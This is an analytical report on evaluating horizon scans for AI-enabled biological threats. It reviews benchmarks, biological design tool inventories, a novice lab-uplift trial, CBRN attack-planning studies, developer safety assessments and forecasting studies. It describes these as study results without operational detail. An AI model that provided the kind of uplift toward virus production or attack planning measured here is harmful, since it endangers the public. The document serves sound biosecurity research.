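Other features of the species test have no equivalent in scanning for AI-enabled biological threats. Two observers can usually settle whether a species has arrived because it has a name and an agreed description, but an issue such as "AI makes protein engineering easier" is not defined that precisely. Britain also has a large network of volunteers who record wildlife and share what they find, whereas a company may know for months about a capability it has not made public.

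Species also arrive more or less independently of one another, while a single new AI model might cause ten listed issues to occur in the same week. Those ten hits would be closer to one successful prediction than to ten, and an evaluator who counted them separately would be far too confident in the result.

The finding about earlier arrivals may have a loose parallel in AI. Something an AI system has done once, in one well-equipped laboratory, seems more likely to become widespread than something no system has done. The British data cannot confirm this for AI. Like the species rule, a rule based on this pattern also could not anticipate anything that had never happened anywhere.

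Hulme suggests using records of near misses for invasive species, such as species that inspectors intercept at the border, because a rise in interceptions may show that an invasion is becoming more likely. Similar records could help with the shortage of events in AI and biology, where near misses would be attempts at misuse that a safeguard or a supplier stopped. Companies would have to share those records, at least as totals.

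### What a fair test needs

A fair test has to begin before anyone knows the outcomes, so the organisers should write resolution criteria for each issue as soon as the panel finishes its list, including a date and a source for the answer. For example: "By 31 December 2029, at least three companies will sell automated laboratory services that an AI agent can order without a person writing the instructions." If nobody can write such a statement for an issue, it should stay in the results as unresolvable. Lonsdale warns that evaluators make screening systems look better when they drop cases with too little information, and the comparison of the bioengineering lists had the same problem with its 16 vague entries.

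The test also needs a comparison list that the panel did not choose. One option is a random sample of topics from that year's preprints and funding records, written up in the same format. Another is a list produced by a simple rule, such as the 20 fastest-growing topics. If as many topics on the comparison list turn out to matter as on the panel's list, the panel has added little. Using the issues that the panel considered and rejected takes less work because they already exist. In the 2020 bioengineering scan, 63 of the 83 issues did not make the final list. Rejected issues can be used to check how well the panel chose among its candidates, but not whether the candidates were good to begin with.

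A test of a scan has to use a realistic mixture of important and unimportant candidates. Lonsdale found that tests of weed screening often used unnatural proportions of notorious weeds and harmless plants. If half of the candidates were important, a scan with the UK centre's accuracy would have a positive predictive value of 72%, five times what the centre achieved in practice.

To count misses, organisers can ask a separate group at the end of the period to name the most important developments without seeing the scan's list, then check which ones the scan had flagged. For each miss, someone should look for documents from before the scan that contained a signal. This helps distinguish a failure of that particular search, such as missing a development that appeared in three preprints, from a limit of scanning in general, where the development left no trace at the time. Developments that the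 organisers excluded from the scope should be counted separately.

Independent judges should then decide what happened, without knowing which items the panel had flagged. Peyton and colleagues used the same expert group leaders as in 2013 wherever they could, to keep decisions about what counted as an arrival consistent. Written criteria could also keep decisions consistent when outsiders make them. Independence matters more in AI and biology, because deciding whether a capability has shifted takes more judgement than identifying a species.

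The judges should review their verdicts some years later. Oxford ragwort escaped from a botanic garden in the 1700s but began to spread widely only in the mid-1900s, so judges checking after ten years would have called a warning about it a false alarm. AI develops faster than ragwort spread, but an AI capability can also go unused until its price falls.

None of this would measure the benefit of scanning, which requires comparing responses. Withholding warnings from some governments as an experiment would be hard to defend. It would be easier to record how long an agency took to prepare for each important development, and to compare those the scan flagged with those it missed. The comparison would be imperfect, since flagged developments may be easier to prepare for, but it would come closer to answering Haubrock and colleagues than another count of hits.

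The biggest practical obstacle is the small number of events. To measure a sensitivity of around 71% to within ten percentage points, an evaluator would need about 80 developments that mattered. At a base rate of 6%, that means more than 1,300 candidates, while the two bioengineering scans scored 70 and 83 candidates. No single panel could supply that many, but several scans together could do so over a decade if they used consistent resolution criteria from the start.

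## Which signals could show that AI has changed biological capability

Capability shifts are a better target for a horizon scan than attacks, but they are easy to miss. Nobody will announce when a beginner with an AI system can do what used to take a trained virologist, so scanners have to infer it from indirect evidence. Six kinds of this evidence are at least partly public.

| Signal | What it measures | When it usually appears |
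|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | What an AI system can answer or do on a fixed test | On or before a model's release |
| Inventories of design tools | Which specialised tools exist, what they do and who can get them | Weeks or months after a tool's release |
| Controlled trials | How much better people do with AI than without it | Six months or more after the models they test |
| Laboratory automation and cost | How much physical work machines can do, and at what price | Often years before most laboratories can use the equipment |
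| Developers' safety assessments | A company's judgement of how far its model could help someone do harm | Usually on the day of release |
| Reported misuse | What people have tried to do with AI | After the event, if at all |

### Benchmarks

The best-known benchmark here is the Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio. It tests knowledge of how to carry out practical virology and fix failed experiments, but excludes explicitly hazardous material. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which accompanied a new AI model, 107 of the 279 questions need no images, and human experts answered 21.1% of those correctly. When the test came out in spring 2025, OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44% on the full version, roughly twice the experts' average. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) reports that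 leading models now match or outperform specialists in troubleshooting virology.

Much of the experts' low score comes from the marking. Each question lists several statements, and a respondent gets credit only for marking all of them correctly. If a question has five statements and errors are unrelated, an expert who judges each statement correctly 75% of the time has a 24% chance (0.75⁵) of getting credit. An expert who is right 85% of the time has a 44% chance (0.85⁵). A moderate improvement in knowledge can therefore nearly double the score, so the headline figures make the gap between model and expert look larger than it is.

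Benchmarks are quick and cheap to run, so they give the earliest warning of the six signals. But they stop being useful once models have passed them, because a test on which AI already beats the experts cannot show whether the next model has crossed a more important threshold. The bigger weakness is that nobody knows how to convert a score into a level of danger. Mueller and Donoughe, who lead SecureBio and its AI work, call this an open question in *2025 in Review* (2026).

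Newer benchmarks are designed to be closer to laboratory practice. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 real decisions from the records of drug-discovery and genomics laboratories and asked AI agents what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) uses raw data from 100 routine tasks, because the tidy charts in scientific papers may hide the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work.

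On current evidence, the best models answer written virology questions better than most virologists but are still unreliable at running a project. The conclusion about running projects is less certain because it rests on only twenty tasks, each attempted once.

### Inventories of biological design tools

Benchmarks for LLMs are of little use for assessing specialised biological design tools. RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, built the Global Risk Index to track these tools. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes how the team defined eight categories of tool, such as protein engineering and vaccine design, and found 1,131 tools from 76 countries. The team then chose 57 of the most advanced, assessed each for misuse-relevant capabilities, maturity and availability, and combined the results into a single score.

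RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 of the 57 tools as "red", meaning high concern, and 15 as "amber", meaning they need case-by-case review. Zakaria reports that over 60% of the red tools are open source, so nobody can recall them.

The 57 tools were not a random sample, so the share of red tools among all 1,131 may differ from 23%. Most of the 57 had appeared in the previous 18 months, which Zakaria also presents as a sign of acceleration. That is weak evidence, because a list of the most advanced tools in a fast-moving field will consist mainly of recent ones. Scanners will learn more about change once the team has repeated the index with the same rules. RAND is building a continuously updated version that will eventually search the web for new tools and use a language model to sort them for expert review.

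An inventory of tools records what developers have released, which may differ greatly from what people use. It can also miss changes in who can use a tool. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body, focuses on tools that materially help with design or experimental planning, especially when an AI agent operates them.

Lee and colleagues tested how well agents choose and run biological tools. Many of the seven LLMs scored around 80% when asked which tool performs a given function, but all did worse when the question described a realistic project. The agents could also run the two tools in the study, though most could not do so consistently, and adding biological detail to the instructions did not reliably help. A tool that looked safe in 2024 because only specialists could run it may therefore need a new rating in 2026, even if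 its code has not changed.

### The Active Site trial

Finding out whether AI helps people do laboratory work requires testing them in a laboratory. Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the largest public trial of this kind in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) reports the results.

The researchers recruited 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. Everyone received four hours of training in using LLMs before being randomly assigned to a group. One group of 77 could use the internet and the latest LLMs from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory. They had goals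 but no instructions, and had to choose the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. The scientists who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them.

Together, the five tasks resembled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a relatively safe virus that cannot reproduce by itself. Three of the tasks formed the core. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task.

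| Task | With LLMs | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| **All three core tasks** | **5.2%** | **6.6%** |

The bottom row shows the main result, in which four people succeeded in the LLM group and five in the other group. Two more successes in the LLM group would have reversed the order.

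With so few successes, the trial could have missed a substantial effect. The success rate with LLMs was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues calculate that they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. They put the chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 17%, at 73%.

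The Active Site trial is better at ruling out a very large effect. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) describes an alarming scenario in which AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps with planning an attack. Righetti, who later co-wrote the trial's paper, estimated that this would raise the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%, with very wide ranges around both figures. The difference between the groups in the trial was −1.4 percentage points, and a standard calculation from the same counts gives an interval of roughly −10 to +7. A ten-point gain from mid-2025 models therefore looks unlikely, particularly since influenza is harder to make than the virus in the trial.

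Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks after the trial ended. They estimated that LLMs made success on a typical similar task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The LLM group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps they monitored, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the same people contributed to the lead at successive steps. The best evidence of a benefit comes from cell culture, where the LLM group succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the LLM group succeeded at that task, compared with 63% of the others, a statistically significant difference.

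The averages also don't show how concentrated the successes were. If success at assembling DNA had been unrelated to success at producing the virus, about 3% of the LLM group and 2% of the internet group would have managed both. But at least 5.2% and 6.6% did, respectively, so a few capable people must have accounted for many of the successes. A trial of average novices may provide little information about people this capable.

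The participants did not have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. A real attempt would be harder in those respects, but a determined person could spend far longer than eight weeks on it.

### Why other trials found more help, or less

The size of the effect depends heavily on the task. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on written questions and computer work, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Those with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Scale Labs, which ran the study with SecureBio and university researchers, says the novices with AI beat trained experts on several benchmarks.

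This does not contradict the Active Site result. On a written test, the AI can supply the whole answer and the person only has to pass it on, but in a laboratory the person still has to act on the advice. On the written questions, the LLMs often scored higher alone than with a novice's help. This part of the study also relied on just ten people, who each answered questions over two months, while 47 others did the coding tasks.

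Planning lies between the two. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, asked 527 non-experts to write plans for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, some using a model that Amazon had not yet released and others using a search engine. Experts scored the plans without knowing which tool each participant had used. Amazon's researchers confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons and found the least uplift for biological weapons.

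Their test for material uplift was strict, however. A gain had to be statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale, both when people planned with AI from the start and when they used it to improve an existing plan. A real gain in only one case would not have counted, so "no material uplift" is a weaker finding than "no uplift". Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the scores are experts' guesses about what would have worked.

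Results also depend on who is using the AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, predicts that lone actors will mainly gain information and troubleshooting help, while an organised group can combine that help with existing skills and equipment. It recommends reporting uplift separately for each kind of user and warns against comparing estimates from different kinds of study. *LLMs didn’t help novices build viruses*, an online essay about the Active Site trial, argues that experts will get dangerous help first, so novices are the wrong people to test.

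In a planning exercise that Anthropic ran for its Claude Mythos Preview model, released in April 2026, PhD-level biologists scored 0.64 on average with the model and 0.37 with the internet alone, though no plan was fully workable. The biggest gap in the evidence is that nobody seems to have published a randomised laboratory trial with experienced biologists. Active Site has suggested running one.

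Finally, trials go out of date. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises a June 2025 meeting of more than 50 experts. One expert pointed out that the research then shaping policy had come out in 2024 and had used models from 2022. The Active Site trial was much quicker, but its models are now well over a year old.

A reanalysis suggests that their age matters. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the AI. In the DNA assembly task, the original coding showed that 56 people in the LLM group had requested the right materials but only 12 had succeeded, which seemed to indicate poor manual technique. But many had also requested wrong materials, and the notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination of materials and a method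 that could have worked in their last attempt. The success rate among those 29 was 41%, about twice what the original coding implied.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given bad advice and that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. They plausibly infer that a new trial could find more uplift. However, the 41% probably overstates how well the rest of the group would have done with the right materials, because people who picked the right materials are likely to have been more careful in the lab too. Better answers to the old questions also don't show that a novice in 2026 would ask good questions.

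### Whether practical skill still limits misuse

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice and find hard to write down, such as recognising by eye that cells are unhealthy. Many biosecurity specialists have regarded it as a strong barrier to biological weapons. They cite cases such as Aum Shinrikyo as evidence that written knowledge is not enough. The Japanese cult had money and trained scientists, but its attempted biological attacks in the early 1990s failed.

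Revill and Jefferson take an intermediate position and argue that information technology has already eroded some parts of this barrier. SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go much further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, arguing that the term lumps together skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without, and can learn to follow a protocol and recognise common failures in weeks to months, but that diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience.

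The disagreement is over which of these skills a dangerous project would require. Jia and colleagues think basic skills could be enough in the simplest cases, while their opponents expect a problem that only an experienced person could fix. Researchers cannot settle the question by attempting such a project.

The Active Site trial partly supports both sides. More than half of the novices without AI learned to grow human cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard to learn without a mentor. This supports Jia and colleagues on basic skills. But about 94% of participants failed to complete the three core tasks, even though they had the equipment and supplies. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM. Some of the erosion may therefore come from video, and a trial that gives video to both groups will not detect it.

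Lack of skill still seems to be a real barrier to long projects, but relying on it for much longer would be unwise. Part of what looked like missing skill in 2025 was bad advice from the models, and AI companies are improving that part fastest.

Several results would show the barrier is weakening. The clearest would be a new trial in which novices with AI completed the whole sequence at a much higher rate, for instance by Righetti's ten percentage points. Other signals would be novices recovering from failures that no manual describes, and participants succeeding in laboratories they had to equip themselves. A rising success rate in the internet-only group would also matter, though a report on AI uplift might barely mention it.

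Even if a trial's result were clear, people could still disagree about the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, forecasters would consider a human-caused outbreak only twice as likely.

### Laboratory automation and cost

Machines could weaken the skill barrier without teaching people new skills. In the best-known demonstration, described in *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), OpenAI connected GPT-5 to robots run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. GPT-5 proposed experiments, the robots carried them out, and the results went back to the model. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026) puts the total at 36,000 experiments. The process cut the cost of making proteins without living cells by 40%.

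Announcements like this are useful early signals because they can appear years before the equipment is widely available, but they are easy to over-interpret. The robots repeated one kind of experiment, with a result that could be measured automatically. The experts Teran interviewed said that cloud labs can automate specific workflows but cannot switch between tasks as a human researcher does. A 40% saving matters to a company that makes a lot of protein, but it does not help someone who does not know which experiment to order.

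A price index for cloud-lab work would be a better signal than press releases. Every six months, horizon scanners could ask several cloud labs to quote for the same basket of harmless jobs, and count how many steps still needed a person at either end. A fall in price alone would mean that specialists could do the work more cheaply, but if the number of human steps also fell, more people might be able to do it.

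### Developers' safety assessments

AI companies can test their models before anyone else sees them, and they have more information than outsiders, including results from versions without safeguards. They have expressed steadily growing concern in their published assessments. Righetti quotes a 2025 warning from OpenAI that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. By April 2026, according to Teran, both OpenAI and Anthropic judged that their newest models could meaningfully help people with some technical background.

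In mid-2026 Anthropic treated its Mythos 5 model as capable of helping with known weapons, which is its lower threshold. It judged that the model fell short of the higher threshold, which concerns new weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July Anthropic also treated a new model, Claude Opus 5, as reaching only the lower threshold. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* said that its general-access model could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could significantly help a malicious user.

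Amazon's finding of no material uplift in biology, published the same summer, does not necessarily contradict this. Amazon tested a different model on people with very little training, while Anthropic was most concerned about well-resourced attackers.

In these documents, a company may be taking a precaution when it "treats" a model as having a capability it could not rule out. A company that sells AI also has reasons to play down a danger that would delay a release, and perhaps to play up one that makes its product look powerful. Scanners will learn more by comparing one company's successive assessments than by comparing different companies, whose tests and thresholds differ. Anthropic's growing uncertainty about its higher threshold is therefore informative, even though its formal conclusion stayed the same.

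### Reported misuse

A confirmed attempt to misuse AI would be the most direct evidence of danger, but it would come after the other signals and would seldom show what difference the AI made. After a soldier blew up a truck outside a Las Vegas hotel on 1 January 2025, police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI said the chatbot had given him information already available on the internet. Even with a record of the conversation, nobody could be certain whether he would have managed without it. A biological case would be even harder to judge, because success would depend on months of work that might not appear in the conversation.

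No publicly confirmed biological attack appears to have depended on AI, but this is weak evidence about capability. On Righetti's estimates, ten years without an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would be 98.5% likely at the original level of risk and still about 90% likely if AI had raised the risk almost sevenfold.

Company records of near misses could reveal more, but a higher total would not necessarily mean that more attempts had occurred, since a company that improves its detection will report more of them even if nothing else has changed.

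### Why five signals can be worth little more than one

Several positive signals can be weaker evidence than they appear, because they may all reflect the same fact. For example, within a month of a company releasing a new model, three benchmarks, the company's safety assessment and a horizon scan might all suggest that beginners can now do more in the laboratory. All five signals may reflect the model's strong performance on written biology questions.

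An example with invented numbers illustrates how much this matters. Before the release, the scanners put the chance of a real shift at 10%. The chance that the model is very good at written questions is 90% if the shift is real and 30% if it is not. A model that is very good at these questions produces each positive signal 90% of the time, and any other model does so 10% of the time.

The probability of one positive signal is then:

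if the shift is real: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

if it is not: 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34

One signal is therefore about 2.4 times as likely if the shift is real, and it raises the odds from 1 in 9 to about 2.4 in 9, a probability of 21%. Somebody who treated all five as independent would multiply by 2.4 five times, or by about 80 in total. The correct calculation for all five is:

if the shift is real: 0.9 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.53

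if it is not: 0.3 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.18

Together, the five signals are only three times as likely if the shift is real as if it is not. The chance that a weaker model produces all five is too small to affect this result.

| Evidence | Chance that the shift is real |
|---|---|
| No signals | 10% |
| One signal | 21% |
| Five signals, wrongly treated as independent | 90% |
| Five signals, allowing for their common cause | 25% |

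The last four signals add only four percentage points. A hundred more of the same kind would add almost nothing, because they could only prove that the model is very good at written questions. Now suppose that a laboratory trial also finds uplift, and that this result is five times as likely if the shift is real as if it is not, however well the model does on written tests. The probability then rises from 25% to about 63%, a far larger increase than the four extra signals produced.

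Real signals overlap in much the same way. Mueller and Donoughe report that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited SecureBio's evaluations in their model or risk documents. If a scan treats a benchmark score, a company assessment that relies on it and a news story about the assessment as separate signals, it counts one result three times. Active Site chose its LLMs partly for their scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, but its participants' success or failure was new evidence. Organisers can avoid most double counting by recording the model, test and data behind each signal before the panel scores it.

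### What open signals miss

Teran notes that the drug-design companies Isomorphic Labs and Nabla do not give outsiders access to their latest models, and that private data are becoming a main source of better performance. Keeping a model private makes it harder to misuse, but also harder to assess. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its cybersecurity abilities, and gave it only to vetted partners. Anthropic announced the model and published tests of it, but another company could have disclosed nothing.

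Evaluations can be secret as well. SecureBio keeps several of its benchmarks private, and RAND plans to reserve the detailed results of its tool observatory for trusted government users. This secrecy is a sensible precaution against spreading dangerous information, and it also keeps test questions out of models' training data. But an independent panel may have to accept a conclusion it can't check. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' discussion suggested publishing the main findings and sharing sensitive details through protected channels.

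State programmes are the hardest to detect. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, in 1972 and then secretly expanded its own programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian maker of medicines. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

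American officials suspected the truth, but some eminent Western scientists found the official Soviet explanation plausible. Outsiders began to understand the size of the programme only after one of its senior scientists defected to Britain in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992. A panel that scanned the open literature in 1985 would have found a suspicious outbreak, an official explanation and experts who disagreed about both, but it would have had no way to discover the extent of the programme.

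A similar programme today could train an AI model on secret data without publishing anything. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* expects states to gain less from AI in relative terms because they are already capable, but warns that even modest gains could matter more when specialists with advanced laboratories make them.

A halt in publishing can occasionally be a signal too. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. Horizon scanners could likewise watch for productive research groups that suddenly stop publishing on AI and biology. Most such gaps will have an innocent explanation, such as a lost grant or a move to a drug company, and the method cannot detect a group that never published.

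## How well experts have forecast AI's biological abilities

A panel that scans for AI-enabled biological threats has to judge when AI will gain an ability and how much difference that ability will make. Two studies by the Forecasting Research Institute make it possible to compare such judgements with what happened. In the 2025 study, experts expected AI to match top virologists on a written test much later than it did. In the 2026 study, forecasters expected AI to help beginners in the laboratory more than it seems to have done.

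### The threshold that AI crossed years early

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes the 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Respondents estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people, then estimated it again for 13 scenarios in which LLMs had reached a particular capability.

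The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising fivefold to 1.5% if an LLM matched the top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a written test of laboratory troubleshooting. The superforecasters' median less than doubled under the same condition, from 0.38% to 0.7%.

Most participants did not expect a model to match the virologists until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then tested five teams of virologists and found that OpenAI's o3 already matched the best team in April 2025, within months of the survey. Models had probably also met another condition, strong performance on long written questions about biological risk.

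Participants may have overestimated virologists rather than underestimated AI. The institute measured the teams only after the survey, so participants had to guess how well virologists would do as well as how fast AI would improve. The virologists' scores are low partly because the test is marked strictly. The published results don't separate the two mistakes. Organisers could avoid the problem by testing people first and telling forecasters the score that AI has to beat.

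Still, an older tournament suggests that forecasters do underrate AI on written tests. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 domain experts and superforecasters about risks to humanity and related trends. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities they had given to the AI results that later occurred.

| What AI achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
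|---|---|---|
| Actual score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Actual score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Actual score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

Experts and superforecasters were both too cautious, superforecasters more so. Across all 38 settled questions, including those on energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate.

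### Forecasts of the laboratory trial

For the 2026 study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results of the Active Site trial, in which novices attempted laboratory tasks with or without LLMs. The main question was how many novices in each group would complete all three core tasks. The table also includes the figures Hong and colleagues assumed when they planned the trial.

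| Median forecast | Internet only | With LLMs | Gain in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 | 2.0 |
| Biosecurity experts | Between the other groups | Between the other groups | | |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 | 2.3 |
| Trial designers' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 21.6 | 2.1 |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** | **−1.4** | **0.8** |

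Superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates, and virologists were furthest away. The virologists' biggest mistake was expecting 30% of beginners to finish the tasks with only the internet, which had little to do with AI. People who have done something for years may forget how hard it was to learn. The virologists expected LLMs to multiply the success rate by a smaller factor than the superforecasters did. These factors come from dividing one median forecast by another, so they give only a rough idea of what individuals thought, but they suggest that calling the virologists the worst forecasters is too simple.

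The trial's designers consulted experts and ran pilot tests, but their assumption was still further off than the median forecast. They used that assumption to decide how many people to recruit, which is partly why the trial was too small to detect a moderate effect.

The trial's small size also makes the forecasts harder to judge. Four of the 77 people in the LLM group succeeded, so the underlying success rate with LLMs could plausibly be from about 2% to 13%. For the internet-only group, the range is about 3% to 14%. The median forecast of 12% for that group was therefore compatible with the result, but the 27% forecast for the LLM group was clearly too high.

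All of the forecast gains are above the trial's plausible range of about −10 to +7 percentage points, though the superforecasters' eight-point gain is only just above it. The trial therefore gives good reason to reject a 15-point gain. It doesn't give good reason to reject a doubling, because the plausible range for the ratio is 0.24 to 2.62, which includes every forecast in the table.

### How reliable the ranking of the groups is

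The differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The institute compared virologists with everyone else, and superforecasters with the two expert groups combined. A p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the groups were alike. The lowest, for the virologists' forecasts of the LLM group, was 0.065, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The other three ranged from 0.18 to 0.73. These tests compare averages, so a few extreme answers could hide a real difference between typical members.

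The institute also repeatedly drew new samples from the forecasts to see whether the order of the groups' medians changed. It stayed the same in more than 75% of the samples. The institute calls this robust, but that word is too strong if the order changed in nearly a quarter of them.

The evidence that the virologists did worse is somewhat better. When the institute scored everyone on 12 questions about the trial, the top 15 forecasters were ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. If group membership made no difference, the chance that all 17 virologists would miss the top 15 would be about 1.5%. But all 12 questions were about the same trial, so a group that misjudged how hard the tasks were would have done badly on many of the questions. A trial with easier tasks could have reversed the ranking.

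### Why forecasters were too slow and then too optimistic

The simplest explanation is that a model's skill on written tests translates poorly into practical help. A model had already matched top virologists on the written test when the 2026 participants made their forecasts, and some forecasters may have assumed its advice would be just as useful in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues point out that a novice may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. In the one task with enough successes to check, people who used LLMs more did no better than those who used them less.

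The trial's participants made a similar mistake. Between the second and eighth weeks, people without LLMs became more convinced that LLMs would have helped them, while people with LLMs became less convinced that the LLMs were helping.

The reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues suggests a different explanation: the mid-2025 models gave too much bad advice. They also handled poorly written prompts much worse than 2026 models do, which matters when the users are beginners. If this is right, forecasters were correct that LLMs could help in a laboratory but expected that help too soon.

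Repeating the trial with current models would help decide between the two explanations. After learning the results, the forecasters' median prediction for success with LLMs was 7% for a repeat in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030. These figures look too low given what Rodriguez and colleagues found about newer models, and the forecasters may have overreacted to one small trial. Half of them predicted between 6% and 7.5% for 2026, but their agreement doesn't make the forecast precise. Even if the true rate were exactly 7%, a group of 77 could easily have anywhere from two to ten successes.

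People may also overestimate the effect of almost any intervention. Hong and colleagues cite research by DellaVigna and Vivalt, which found that forecasters overestimated effects, on average, in social science experiments. This tendency would explain the 2026 error even if forecasters had not misunderstood AI in particular, but it would not explain the 2025 error.

The 2022 tournament suggests that people may instead underrate progress in software and overrate progress in physical technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Laboratory work is more like these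 technologies than like a written test.

In all these cases, superforecasters expected less change than the experts did. This made them less accurate on AI tests and more accurate on hydrogen, carbon capture and the laboratory trial. They may have forecast the 2026 trial well because they usually expect little change, and the trial found little. If so, they will probably be too slow to notice when AI begins to help people substantially in the laboratory.

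The two biology studies can't settle which explanation is right, because they surveyed panels with different mixes of expertise and their main tests are only one early threshold and one trial. Neither study tests anyone's estimate of epidemic risk.

### Conditional forecasts

The 1.5% figure in the 2025 study is a conditional forecast, which estimates how likely something is if something else happens first. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* specifies that the figure is the risk for 2028 if an LLM achieved the test result in the first quarter of 2026.

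An overall estimate combines the risk with and without the capability:

overall risk = (chance that the capability arrives × risk if it does) + (chance that it does not × risk if it does not)

Suppose an expert gives the capability a 10% chance of arriving by early 2026 and puts the later risk at 1.5% if it arrives and 0.17% if it doesn't. Only the 1.5% comes from the study.

overall risk = (0.10 × 1.5%) + (0.90 × 0.17%) ≈ 0.15% + 0.15% = 0.3%

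Half of the overall risk comes from a scenario that the expert thinks unlikely. The next table keeps both conditional risks the same and changes only the chance that the capability arrives.

| Chance that the capability arrives in time | Overall risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 100% | 1.5% |

When o3 matched the virologists, an expert who stood by these numbers should have raised the overall estimate from 0.3% to 1.5%. A sensible expert would have started raising it earlier, as models approached the threshold. The expert should also have reconsidered other capabilities they expected in the 2030s, because those may be closer too if this one arrived more than five years early.

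An expert could still have good reasons to settle on a different figure. Experts probably raised their estimates partly because the test result would be a sign of rapid AI progress in general. If they later decided that the test was a poor guide to practical ability, they should lower the 1.5%. New safeguards could lower it too. In a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%, or 0.4% if AI companies also made their safeguards harder to bypass and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders.

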